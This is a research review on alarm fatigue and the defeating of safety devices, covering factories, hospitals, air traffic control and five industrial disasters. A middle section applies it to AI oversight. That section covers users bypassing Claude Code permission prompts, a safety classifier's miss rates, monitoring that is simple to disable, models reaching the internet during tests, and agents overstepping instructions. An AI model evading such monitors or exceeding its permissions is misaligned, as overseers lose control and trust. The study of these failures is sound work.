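Experienced staff with a good view of the danger may not need such an order. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 497 alerts warning controllers at five facilities that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, or more aircraft that came too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

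Their good record does not seem to depend on unusually good equipment. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. A controller who is already following the aircraft on radar can check for danger before the alarm sounds, much as the students could with their check button. But this was a study of existing workplaces, without random assignment of controllers to good or bad alarms, and five facilities are too few to rule out a modest cry-wolf effect.

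In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots performed a task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alert gave more false alarms, they complied with it less and did better on the flying task. Ignoring the alert left them more attention for their main job, which is one reason people ignore bad alarms. Reliability does not always affect compliance, however. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants who watched road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low.

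### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 undergraduates, who used a joystick to follow a target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some had no alarm for the gauge, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right in 60% of trials. The errors of this imperfect alarm were all false alarms for half of the students who had it and all misses for the other half.

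Dixon and colleagues scored how well the students told real faults from harmless readings, on a scale where zero means guessing. The average was 3.20 with the perfect alarm, 3.03 with no alarm, 2.61 with the alarm that missed faults and 2.04 with the one that gave false alarms. An alarm with many false alarms was therefore worse than none. It also made the students worse at their joystick work while it was silent, which suggests they no longer trusted its silence.

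The students still responded to 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% for students with the perfect alarm. Their score fell mostly because they also went along with 35% of the false ones. This is almost the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and it shows that false alarms can do damage even when people take them seriously.

In the chemical plant experiments, misses damaged students' trust in the green light that meant a container was fine, but false alarms did not. When the green light's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, students who could check went from checking almost no green lights to checking about 40% of them. With the extra task, the same fall led them to check only about 9%.

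Given these results, raising an alarm's threshold to reduce false alarms is risky, because the alarm will then miss more dangers and busy people may still assume there is no danger when it doesn't sound. The results don't settle whether false alarms or missed dangers are worse.

### Pay for output

The students in these experiments had little reason to ignore an alarm they believed, but Brandhorst and Kluge (2022) gave people a reason to break a safety rule they understood. In *Incentive schemes increase risky behavior in a safety-critical working task*, 59 participants learned to start up a simulated wastewater treatment plant and then ran it for a simulated year, over about five hours. They had 48 opportunities to break the rules. Participants who received a bonus or were paid up front committed significantly more violations than those who were paid continuously.

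*When the tension is rising*, an earlier experiment with a simulated water treatment plant, had 166 engineering students choose between a safe, compulsory procedure and a forbidden one that produced more. The students knew that their pay would depend on their performance. The tension they perceived between work and safety was a strong driver of violations. The experimenters also tried several countermeasures, including rewards, punishments and telling participants the results of audits. Whether participants kept to the rules depended partly on the design of these measures and on whether they accepted them.

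Experiments like these can show that pay causes violations, because the experimenter controls the pay. They are weaker evidence of how often it would do so at an AI company. Students who broke the rules did not pollute a real river or let down real colleagues. Their careers were not at stake, and no manager ordered them to carry on, which is one of the most common forms of production pressure. These omissions could bias the results in either direction, since a real engineer has more to lose both by stopping work and by causing an accident.

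### A race between two players

The AI race models in the previous section are based on the assumption that competitors will cut safety when it benefits them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a similar model into a game and analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online.

Each pair of players took the roles of two companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose with the share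 of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows how often players chose Unsafe after the opening round. The other columns give each player's expected points if both players always made the same choice in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected points, both always Safe | Expected points, both always Unsafe |
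|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

When the maximum risk was 10%, Unsafe was a reasonable choice, because two reckless players could expect a slightly higher payoff than two careful ones. At 90%, two reckless players could expect to lose almost everything, but players still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Players had a strong incentive to take a single shortcut. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a player chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against someone who always chooses Safe. The player wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. The same incentive is central to the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

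Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and found that they were not. Players' taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The drop from 64% to 56%, about a third of a standard deviation, is more encouraging, but the comparison is weak. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other differences between players, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

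A rival's last choice was a better predictor of what a player would do next. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 66%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that allowed for this, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

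The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that excluded players' opening moves. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the results do not establish cause and effect.

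The experiment also cannot show whether competition made people less safe, because it had no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, found that people often take more risks when this could improve their rank, especially if they are unlikely to win otherwise. The size of the effect depends on the rules of the contest.

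No group played the game with a possible remedy in place, such as an enforceable promise to choose Safe or an agreed slowdown. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing such measures next. For now, only models support the idea that these measures would calm a race between people.

Unlike in a real AI race, players could see their exact risk of a setback in every round, so nobody had to decide whether a warning was false. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test whether people would be more or less careful if strangers bore much of the harm.

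## Surveys and counts of defeated and ignored alarms

Researchers have studied how often people defeat safety devices outside the laboratory by surveying safety experts about factory machines and recording how hospital staff respond to patient-monitor alarms. Some comparable figures now exist for AI systems.

### Guards on German machines

Germany's statutory accident insurers kept finding machines whose guards someone had bridged or removed. As Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) explain in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, nobody had a reliable estimate of how common this was, or knew why people did it. The insurers' researchers gave a two-page questionnaire to inspectors and safety engineers at training centres. Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard in a factory.

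*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on 940 of the short questionnaires and 202 detailed cases. By the experts' average estimate, people had defeated 37% of the safeguards in metalworking firms, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Operators rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did. Many worked faster with the guard defeated and suffered no consequences, and on some machines certain jobs were impossible unless someone defeated the guard. According to a DGUV press release on the study, most of the machines were recently built and carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European rules. Some suppliers explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

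The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 17.2% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. A permanent defeat is especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about it.

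When asked when people defeat safeguards most, 63.3% of respondents chose fault clearance, 52.1% set-up and 51.1% repair. Someone clearing a jam often needs to see the parts move, but the interlock stops the parts as soon as the guard opens. People defeat movable guards more than any other type of safeguard. 45.4% of respondents said this happened frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Manufacturers' staff defeat safeguards too, mostly during installation and test runs, and 21.3% of respondents had seen them do it. A few machines arrived with a substitute actuator, a spare part that keeps a door switch closed while the door is open.

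The 2006 figure of 37% is for metalworking, while the later figure of 27.2% covers all sectors, so the two are not directly comparable. In the later survey, the figure for wood and metal firms was 39.6%, slightly higher than the 2006 figure. However, 57.3% of the later respondents thought that defeat had become rarer over the previous decade.

The two surveys may have measured different things. Lüken and colleagues give the 37% as a share of safeguards, the press release gives it as a share of machines, and the later survey asked about machines. These shares can differ greatly. If every machine has three guards and each guard independently has a 14% chance of being defeated, about 36% of machines will have at least one defeated guard. Both surveys also rely on experts' impressions, which varied widely in the later one, and the researchers recruited the experts in different ways. The figures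 are good evidence that defeat is common, but they don't reliably show whether it is becoming less common.

### What the managers knew

Just over half of the later respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard, while 16.9% answered with a clear no. Respondents whose superiors tolerated defeat estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% among those whose superiors did not. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by defeat (36.8% compared with 17.9%).

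DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* calls the correlation statistically significant, and the survey report concludes that managers have an immense influence. That may well be true, but the survey cannot show it. Suppose a manager has a 5% chance of noticing any one defeated machine. The chance that the manager knows of at least one is then 40% in a firm with 10 such machines and 64% in a firm with 20. Managers would therefore be more likely to know of defeated machines where there were more of them, even if managers had no influence. Awkward machines could also explain both why safeguards are defeated and why managers tolerate it.

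Firm size, another possible explanation, explains little of the 10-percentage-point gap the survey found between tolerant and other firms. Respondents in firms with fewer than 50 employees did report both more tolerance (59.1%, against 45% in large firms) and more defeated machines (37.1%, against 23.1%). But if size were the only cause, and medium-sized firms fell in between, the gap would be about 1 percentage point.

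DGUV treats the 50.7% as the share of companies whose managers tolerate defeat, but a manager can know about a defeat without accepting it. Many respondents were outside advisers, and an adviser to thirty firms could answer yes because of one manager in one of them.

### Alarms at the bedside

A nurse can silence a monitor with a button, widen its alarm limits or ignore the alarm, so hospital staff seldom need tape or wire. Alarm fatigue is the clinical name for the cry-wolf effect, though it covers irrelevant alarms as well as false ones.

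Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were only text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms of six kinds that signal a dangerous heart rhythm, and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

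The 88.8% is easy to misquote because it applies to only about 0.5% of the alarms in the study. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which only 15.3% of intensive care alarms were false and 70.8% were valid. Much of the disagreement could come from differing definitions. A monitor may correctly detect a fast heartbeat in a child who is only upset. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues therefore separated valid alarms from actionable ones, which warrant treatment or a second opinion, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). In a children's intensive care unit, 75.6% of the alarms about patients' condition were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 1% were actionable.

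Bonafide and colleagues also tested whether alarms that needed no action slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours and timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look in after a potentially critical alarm. They then compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Three quarters within |
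|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses' responses were slower across the whole range after more useless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses, which are the most likely to result in a death, became much slower. Either alarm fatigue or a heavy workload could explain the pattern, since a very sick patient sets off many alarms and also keeps the nurse busy. The study was too small to separate the two explanations.

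Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses for more than 500 hours. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms, so they were still paying attention to the alarms. But response times rose by 15% with every hour of the shift, which would triple them over eight hours if the increase compounds. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses with less than a year's experience were among the fastest to respond, as were those who had already answered an alarm that needed action. The researchers suspected that years of exposure to useless alarms might affect response times more than exposure in the previous two hours.

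Later counts suggest that most alarms still get little response. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study in which nurses on a general children's unit did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they judged that no action was needed. That judgement is usually correct when 99% of a ward's alarms are nonactionable. The conduct of the intensive care nurses in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* is harder to defend. In 57.65% of cases, they silenced, switched off, ignored or were slow to answer an alarm without investigating its cause, which includes the hospital version of reset and resume. A training manual reduced the figure only from 61.1% to 53.06%.

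The most reassuring evidence comes from *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added only one second. For less serious alarms the median was 132 seconds, and only about 5 extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, so these times don't show when anybody helped the patient. In interviews, staff described alarms that went on sounding because each person in the team thought they were somebody else's responsibility.

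The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, according to its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). Eighty of them ended in death. Someone had wrongly turned off an alarm in 36 events, and the settings were wrong in 21. One man with a head injury died in 2010 after monitors had signalled his rising heart rate and falling oxygen for about an hour. Staff came only when another alarm showed that he had stopped breathing. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number is certainly higher, and nobody can calculate from these reports how often an ignored alarm leads to a death.

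### Devices that obstruct and devices that distract

Machine operators may defeat even a completely accurate factory guard because it gets in the way of their work. Bedside monitors don't stop nurses from working, but their alarms take attention, nearly always for no benefit, so nurses get into the habit of ignoring them. Reducing false alarms would therefore help nurses but not machine operators.

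AI monitors could be ignored or defeated. A monitor that sends flags to an engineer could easily end up ignored, like the bedside monitor, because the engineer can keep working and most flags will be false if danger is rare. A monitor that halts a training run or blocks an agent is more like the guard, since every stop gives the engineer a reason to bypass it.

A permission prompt combines the two problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for approval before running a command and could not continue without an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they can be critical when they read what they are asked to approve.

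Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent for coding work. At some point, it replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, the decline is consistent with alarm fatigue.

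Many users had also turned off the prompts, much as machine operators defeat safety devices. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether. Some 62% of users had at some time either used this mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. All these people were customers or hired testers. A developer's own engineers may understand the danger better, but they also have deadlines, so they could turn off prompts more or less often.

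### Published error rates of AI monitors

The automatic check is a classifier, an AI model that judges each risky action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier's fast first stage had a false positive (false alarm) rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions from the company's own employees. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, that stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions.

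Blocking one harmless action in twelve would have led many users to bypass the check again, so Anthropic added a second stage that reasons at length about the actions the first stage flags. The false positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%.

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, Bayes' rule implies that only about 1% of the first stage's flags are right, compared with about 17% of the blocks after both stages. Users therefore have much more reason to take those blocks seriously. The downside is less certain, because the 17% miss rate is based on only about 9 misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that the new check is an improvement for people who would otherwise have no protection, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

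Filtering also determines how much work reaches human reviewers. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found that filters leave about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. Careful reviewers could handle that load, which is tiny compared with 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Whether those 50 are the runs most worth reading depends on what the filters discard. The blog adds that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents and is simple to disable.

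Real incidents can be rare even among flagged records. After discovering that some of its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found only the four incidents the company already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. No team of people could have read all the flagged transcripts. Because these were old records, nobody had to stop work when one was flagged, so the search is weak evidence of how staff would treat live alarms.

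Counting also requires a record, which defeating a monitor can remove. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had applied a setting meant only for internal use to the accounts of roughly 50,000 contractors. The setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. Reviewers received no flags from about 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic had to run another model over the raw transcripts to find out what the contractors had asked.

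## Accident inquiries in plants, mines, rigs and railways

Surveys can show how often people defeat safety devices, but seldom what a particular defeat led to. Investigators are more likely to find out after a disaster, because they can question the people involved, read their logs and test the equipment. After five disasters between 1984 and 2010, people claimed that someone had defeated a safety device beforehand. Most of these claims were at least partly true, but the defeat did not always cause the harm.

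### Chernobyl

On the night of 25 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were preparing to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam could provide emergency power to the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The reactor exploded during the test. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

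At 14:00 on 25 April, the staff closed the valves of the emergency core cooling system, which feeds water into the reactor if a large pipe breaks. The electricity grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test. The reactor ran for about 11 more hours with this system blocked, mostly at half power. Soon after midnight the power fell almost to zero, for reasons that remain unclear, and the staff could raise it only to 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. They went ahead anyway, and at 00:43 they blocked a trip that would have shut down the reactor if both turbines stopped. The test began at 01:23:04. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later, and within seconds a surge of power destroyed the reactor.

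That August, Soviet experts presented their findings in Vienna. *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, 1986) attributed the disaster to "a combination of several unlikely events", and the delegation mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules. A group of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this, but changed its mind on several points in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

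| What the staff did | 1986 judgement | 1992 judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the emergency cooling | Broke the rules | Had the chief engineer's permission; no effect on the accident |
| Blocked the two-turbine trip | Removed a trip that would have saved the reactor | Followed the rules for low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| Disabled the low-water trip | Removed a protection | Left it at the wrong limit, but it still worked |
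| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Broke the rules | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| Kept too few control rods in the reactor | Broke the rules | Broke the rules, with worse effects than the experts had realised |

The 1992 experts put more weight on the reactor's design. Steam bubbles in its cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction, which then produced more steam. Control rods slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons, the particles that sustain it. But most rods had a length of graphite attached below them, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and sped up the reaction there until the absorbing part of the rod arrived. A full descent took 18 seconds. An emergency shutdown with nearly all the rods raised could therefore cause a power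 surge.

The IAEA group thought this had probably been decisive, though it could not be certain what started the surge. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the group published as an annex, said that pressing the shutdown button started the accident, but the commission could not establish why the operator pressed it.

Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised to change the design, but did not. Proposed limits on raising the rods never took effect either, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Neglecting this warning probably mattered more than the staff's blocking of any safety device on the night of the accident.

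The operators did break one important rule, which required them to shut down the reactor if the number of control rods inside it fell to the equivalent of 15. A calculation made after the accident put the number just before the test at 8. But the operators thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the reactor, and did not know that it also affected whether they could shut the reactor down safely. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The staff had already run the reactor below the limit for more than six hours the previous morning, and nothing had happened.

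Production pressure had affected the design as well as the test. Abagyan and colleagues explained that, because each reactor produced so much power, only a short list of faults would shut it down automatically. The Soviet commission found that the designers had rejected automatic switching between two limits for the low-water trip because it could cause a complete shutdown. They told the operators to switch the limits by hand, which the commission described as "a deep faith in the operator's complete reliability".

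The IAEA group still criticised the operators, above all for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It also thought that running for 11 hours without emergency cooling showed how lightly the plant treated its protections, even though the plant had permission and the cooling system would not have prevented the explosion.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, thought the revision did not go far enough. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) rejected the group's claim that a high flow of cooling water had helped make the reactor unstable. He had an interest in clearing the staff, but he had objected to this claim as early as 1987, and the Soviet commission agreed that the extra pumps had, if anything, hindered the surge.

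### Bhopal

The pesticide factory at Bhopal in India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, stored a toxic liquid called methyl isocyanate. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of the liquid and reacted with it. The tank overheated and a cloud of gas spread over the city. A year later, Weisman reported in *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility* that the gas had killed at least 2,000 people and injured 200,000. Later estimates of the deaths are much higher.

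The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes three protections the factory had against this, none of which was in operation that night. A refrigeration system was meant to keep the liquid cold, so that it would react slowly with water or other contaminants. If gas escaped from the tank, a scrubber could neutralise it with caustic soda, and a flare could burn it.

The best evidence for this comes from Union Carbide's own investigation, whose findings went against the company's interests. The Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that campaigns for the survivors, quotes those findings on its page *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*. Staff had put the scrubber on standby on 23 October, after the unit that made the chemical closed down, and had taken the flare out of service for maintenance. The refrigeration had been off since June, according to a further extract in the charity's *UCC's Report*, so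 the liquid was at 15 to 20°C instead of about 0°C.

Each step may have seemed reasonable because the factory had already made as much methyl isocyanate as it needed and had closed the unit. But the tanks still held about 85 tonnes of the chemical. A case study from ICMR, an Indian publisher of business cases, attributes the decision to the factory's manager, who reportedly thought an inactive plant no longer needed these systems. It estimates that turning off the refrigeration saved a few hundred rupees a day in electricity. At 300 rupees a day, the saving between June and the disaster would have been about 50,000 rupees, or roughly $4,500 at the time. These details are less reliable than the company's own admissions, but they are consistent with the factory's cost-cutting.

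Bhopal also resembles the drift Rasmussen described, because the factory lost one layer of protection after another over nearly six months. The staff could have restored the refrigeration or emptied the tanks at any time during those months.

The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reported that Union Carbide suggested somebody might have put the water in the tank on purpose. In a later study, consultants hired by the company blamed a disgruntled worker with a hose. They pointed to a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets. This evidence is circumstantial, and the workers on duty denied the story. The main alternative explanation is that water leaked into the tank while workers were washing out pipes.

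Srinivasan Varadarajan, the Indian scientist who led the government's technical inquiry, doubted that a saboteur would have known what to do. He pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* that the safety manuals found at the plant did not mention the danger of water reacting with the stored chemical.

Even if sabotage explained how the water got in, it would not excuse the missing protections. When Union Carbide raised the possibility of sabotage at a news conference, it also conceded that the refrigeration, the flare and an alarm had not been working. In its own report, the company accepted that a colder tank would have reacted more slowly and given the staff considerably more time to respond. It is less clear how much the other devices would have helped, because the scrubber and the flare may have been too small for such a large release.

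### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Mining machines in the United States carry monitors for methane, a gas that seeps out of coal and can explode when it makes up about 5% of the air. The monitor gives a warning at 1% and must cut the machine's power at 2%. Miners can "bridge" the monitor by wiring around it, so that the machine keeps running however much methane the monitor detects.

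After the disaster, former employees claimed that people at Massey's mines had routinely done this. The company denied it, and Mining Monthly's *UBB handheld monitor recorded elevated gas* describes a continuing dispute about it between Massey and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. Investigators therefore recovered the monitors from the longwall machine, a large coal cutter close to where the explosion began, and had them tested. According to the Associated Press, the head of the state's mine safety office announced that nobody had tampered with them before the explosion.

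The former employees' claims had some basis, however. Mining Monthly's *WV officials release final UBB report* notes that prosecutors later charged Gary May, a former superintendent of the mine, with conspiring to obstruct federal safety enforcement. May pleaded guilty. Among other things, prosecutors said that in February 2010, about seven weeks before the explosion, he had ordered somebody to rewire the methane monitor on a different cutting machine so that the machine could keep running.

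The pressure to produce coal was not hidden either. In 2005 Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, sent a memo telling superintendents to ignore requests to do anything other than "run coal". He sent another memo shortly afterwards saying that this did not make safety less important.

But the bridged monitor did not cause the explosion. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA links Upper Big Branch explosion to methane, coal dust*, federal investigators thought that sparks from the longwall machine had probably ignited a small amount of methane. Water sprays on the machine should have controlled the sparks and the dust, but some were missing or not working properly. Coal dust then turned a small fire into a huge explosion. The sprays were also a safety device, and the mine had made them ineffective through neglect, which doesn't require anyone to rewire a device or order it disabled.

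Massey's own investigation contradicted both the federal inquiry and an independent one. It concluded that a "massive inundation of natural gas" had entered the mine and that nobody could have prevented it, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. If Massey had been right, the sprays and the dust, and the company's responsibility for them, would have mattered much less. Its explanation should therefore carry less weight than the federal findings, which rest on interviews with 269 people, about 88,000 pages of documents and tests on thousands of pieces of evidence, according to MSHA, the federal agency.

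### Deepwater Horizon

Two weeks after the mine explosion, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 workers. That July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal board that the rig's general alarm had been "inhibited". As WBUR reported in *Worker* (2010), the system still checked for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, and sent its readings to a computer screen. But somebody had disabled the sounds and lights that would have warned the crew.

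Williams testified that the alarm was disabled because the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew "at three o'clock in the morning" (Claims Journal, 2010). The legal writer Jason Beahm quotes Williams as saying that this applied from the offshore installation manager, the most senior person on the rig, down. The alarm had been disabled for a year, according to PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says*. Williams told supervisors about it and learned that the orders were to leave it alone, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

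Transocean, which owned the rig and employed Williams, replied with statements from crew members who had heard alarms. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, which found no gas detectors faulty or inhibited. The company said it had set up the general alarm this way on purpose, in line with accepted practice at sea.

Both accounts can be true. A gas detector may work and put a warning on a screen while the sirens stay silent, so Transocean's evidence about the detectors does not refute Williams's complaint about the sirens. People may also have heard other alarms, or the general alarm after somebody set it off by hand.

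It is also unclear from the complaint whether the setting was unreasonable. Frequent false alarms at night would have tired the crew and led them to ignore the siren, much as useless alarms seem to slow nurses' responses. Turning off the automatic siren could be a legitimate override if someone on watch checked every warning and was ready to sound the alarm at once, but it would be much harder to defend if that person had to hesitate or had too many warnings to handle.

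It is uncertain whether the silence cost lives. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. The alarm did not go off by itself, and workers had to warn people over the loudspeakers, according to Fox News' *Rig worker*. An earlier warning might have given people time to leave the most dangerous parts of the rig, or to shut down engines that could ignite the gas. It could not have stopped the gas, which escaped because the crew had lost control of the well.

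### Southall

On 19 September 1997, an express train from Swansea to London went through a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train that was crossing the line. The crash killed seven people and injured 139. The express had two devices that might have prevented the crash, and neither was working.

The older device, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), sounds a bell in the driver's cab as the train approaches a green signal and a horn if the signal shows caution or stop. If the driver does not acknowledge the horn alarm by pressing a button within a few seconds, AWS trips the brakes. Maintenance staff had failed to repair the faulty AWS in that cab overnight, and another driver had isolated it earlier the same day because of the fault. The driver on the journey to London knew that it was off.

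The newer device, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), calculates the train's safe speed and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. The train carried ATP as part of a trial, but nobody had switched it on. The equipment had been unreliable, not all drivers were trained to use it, and the train company, Great Western Trains, did not insist on its use. The railway authorities had also decided against installing ATP across the country because they thought it would cost too much for the number of lives it would save.

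The driver missed two caution signals before the red one. A public inquiry led by John Uff, an engineer and barrister, identified this as the immediate cause, but also blamed the companies involved. Great Western Trains had not repaired the AWS and had managed the ATP trial poorly. Railtrack, which ran the tracks and signals, had no effective rule to stop an express running normally without AWS. Great Western could have turned the train round at Swansea to put the cab with a working AWS at the front, but this would have taken time and disrupted the timetable.

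With a working AWS, the driver would have heard a horn before each of the two caution signals. That would probably have been enough, although drivers can cancel the horn out of habit and carry on. ATP would almost certainly have stopped the train, because it does not rely on the driver's attention. Southall is the clearest of the five cases in which an unused device would have prevented the deaths. The defeat also looked the most ordinary, since a driver had isolated a faulty device and the company had not made people use a new one.

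### Comparing the five cases

| Disaster | Device | Who defeated it, and how long before | Pressure | Did the defeat cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Emergency cooling and a reactor trip | Staff, under plant procedures; 11 hours and 40 minutes | Demand for electricity and a delayed test | Probably not |
| Bhopal | Refrigeration, scrubber and flare | Factory staff and managers; over 5 months for the refrigeration, 6 weeks for the scrubber | Costs at an idle unit | It made the disaster worse, but how much is uncertain |
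| Upper Big Branch | Methane monitor on another machine | A superintendent; 7 weeks | Coal production | No |
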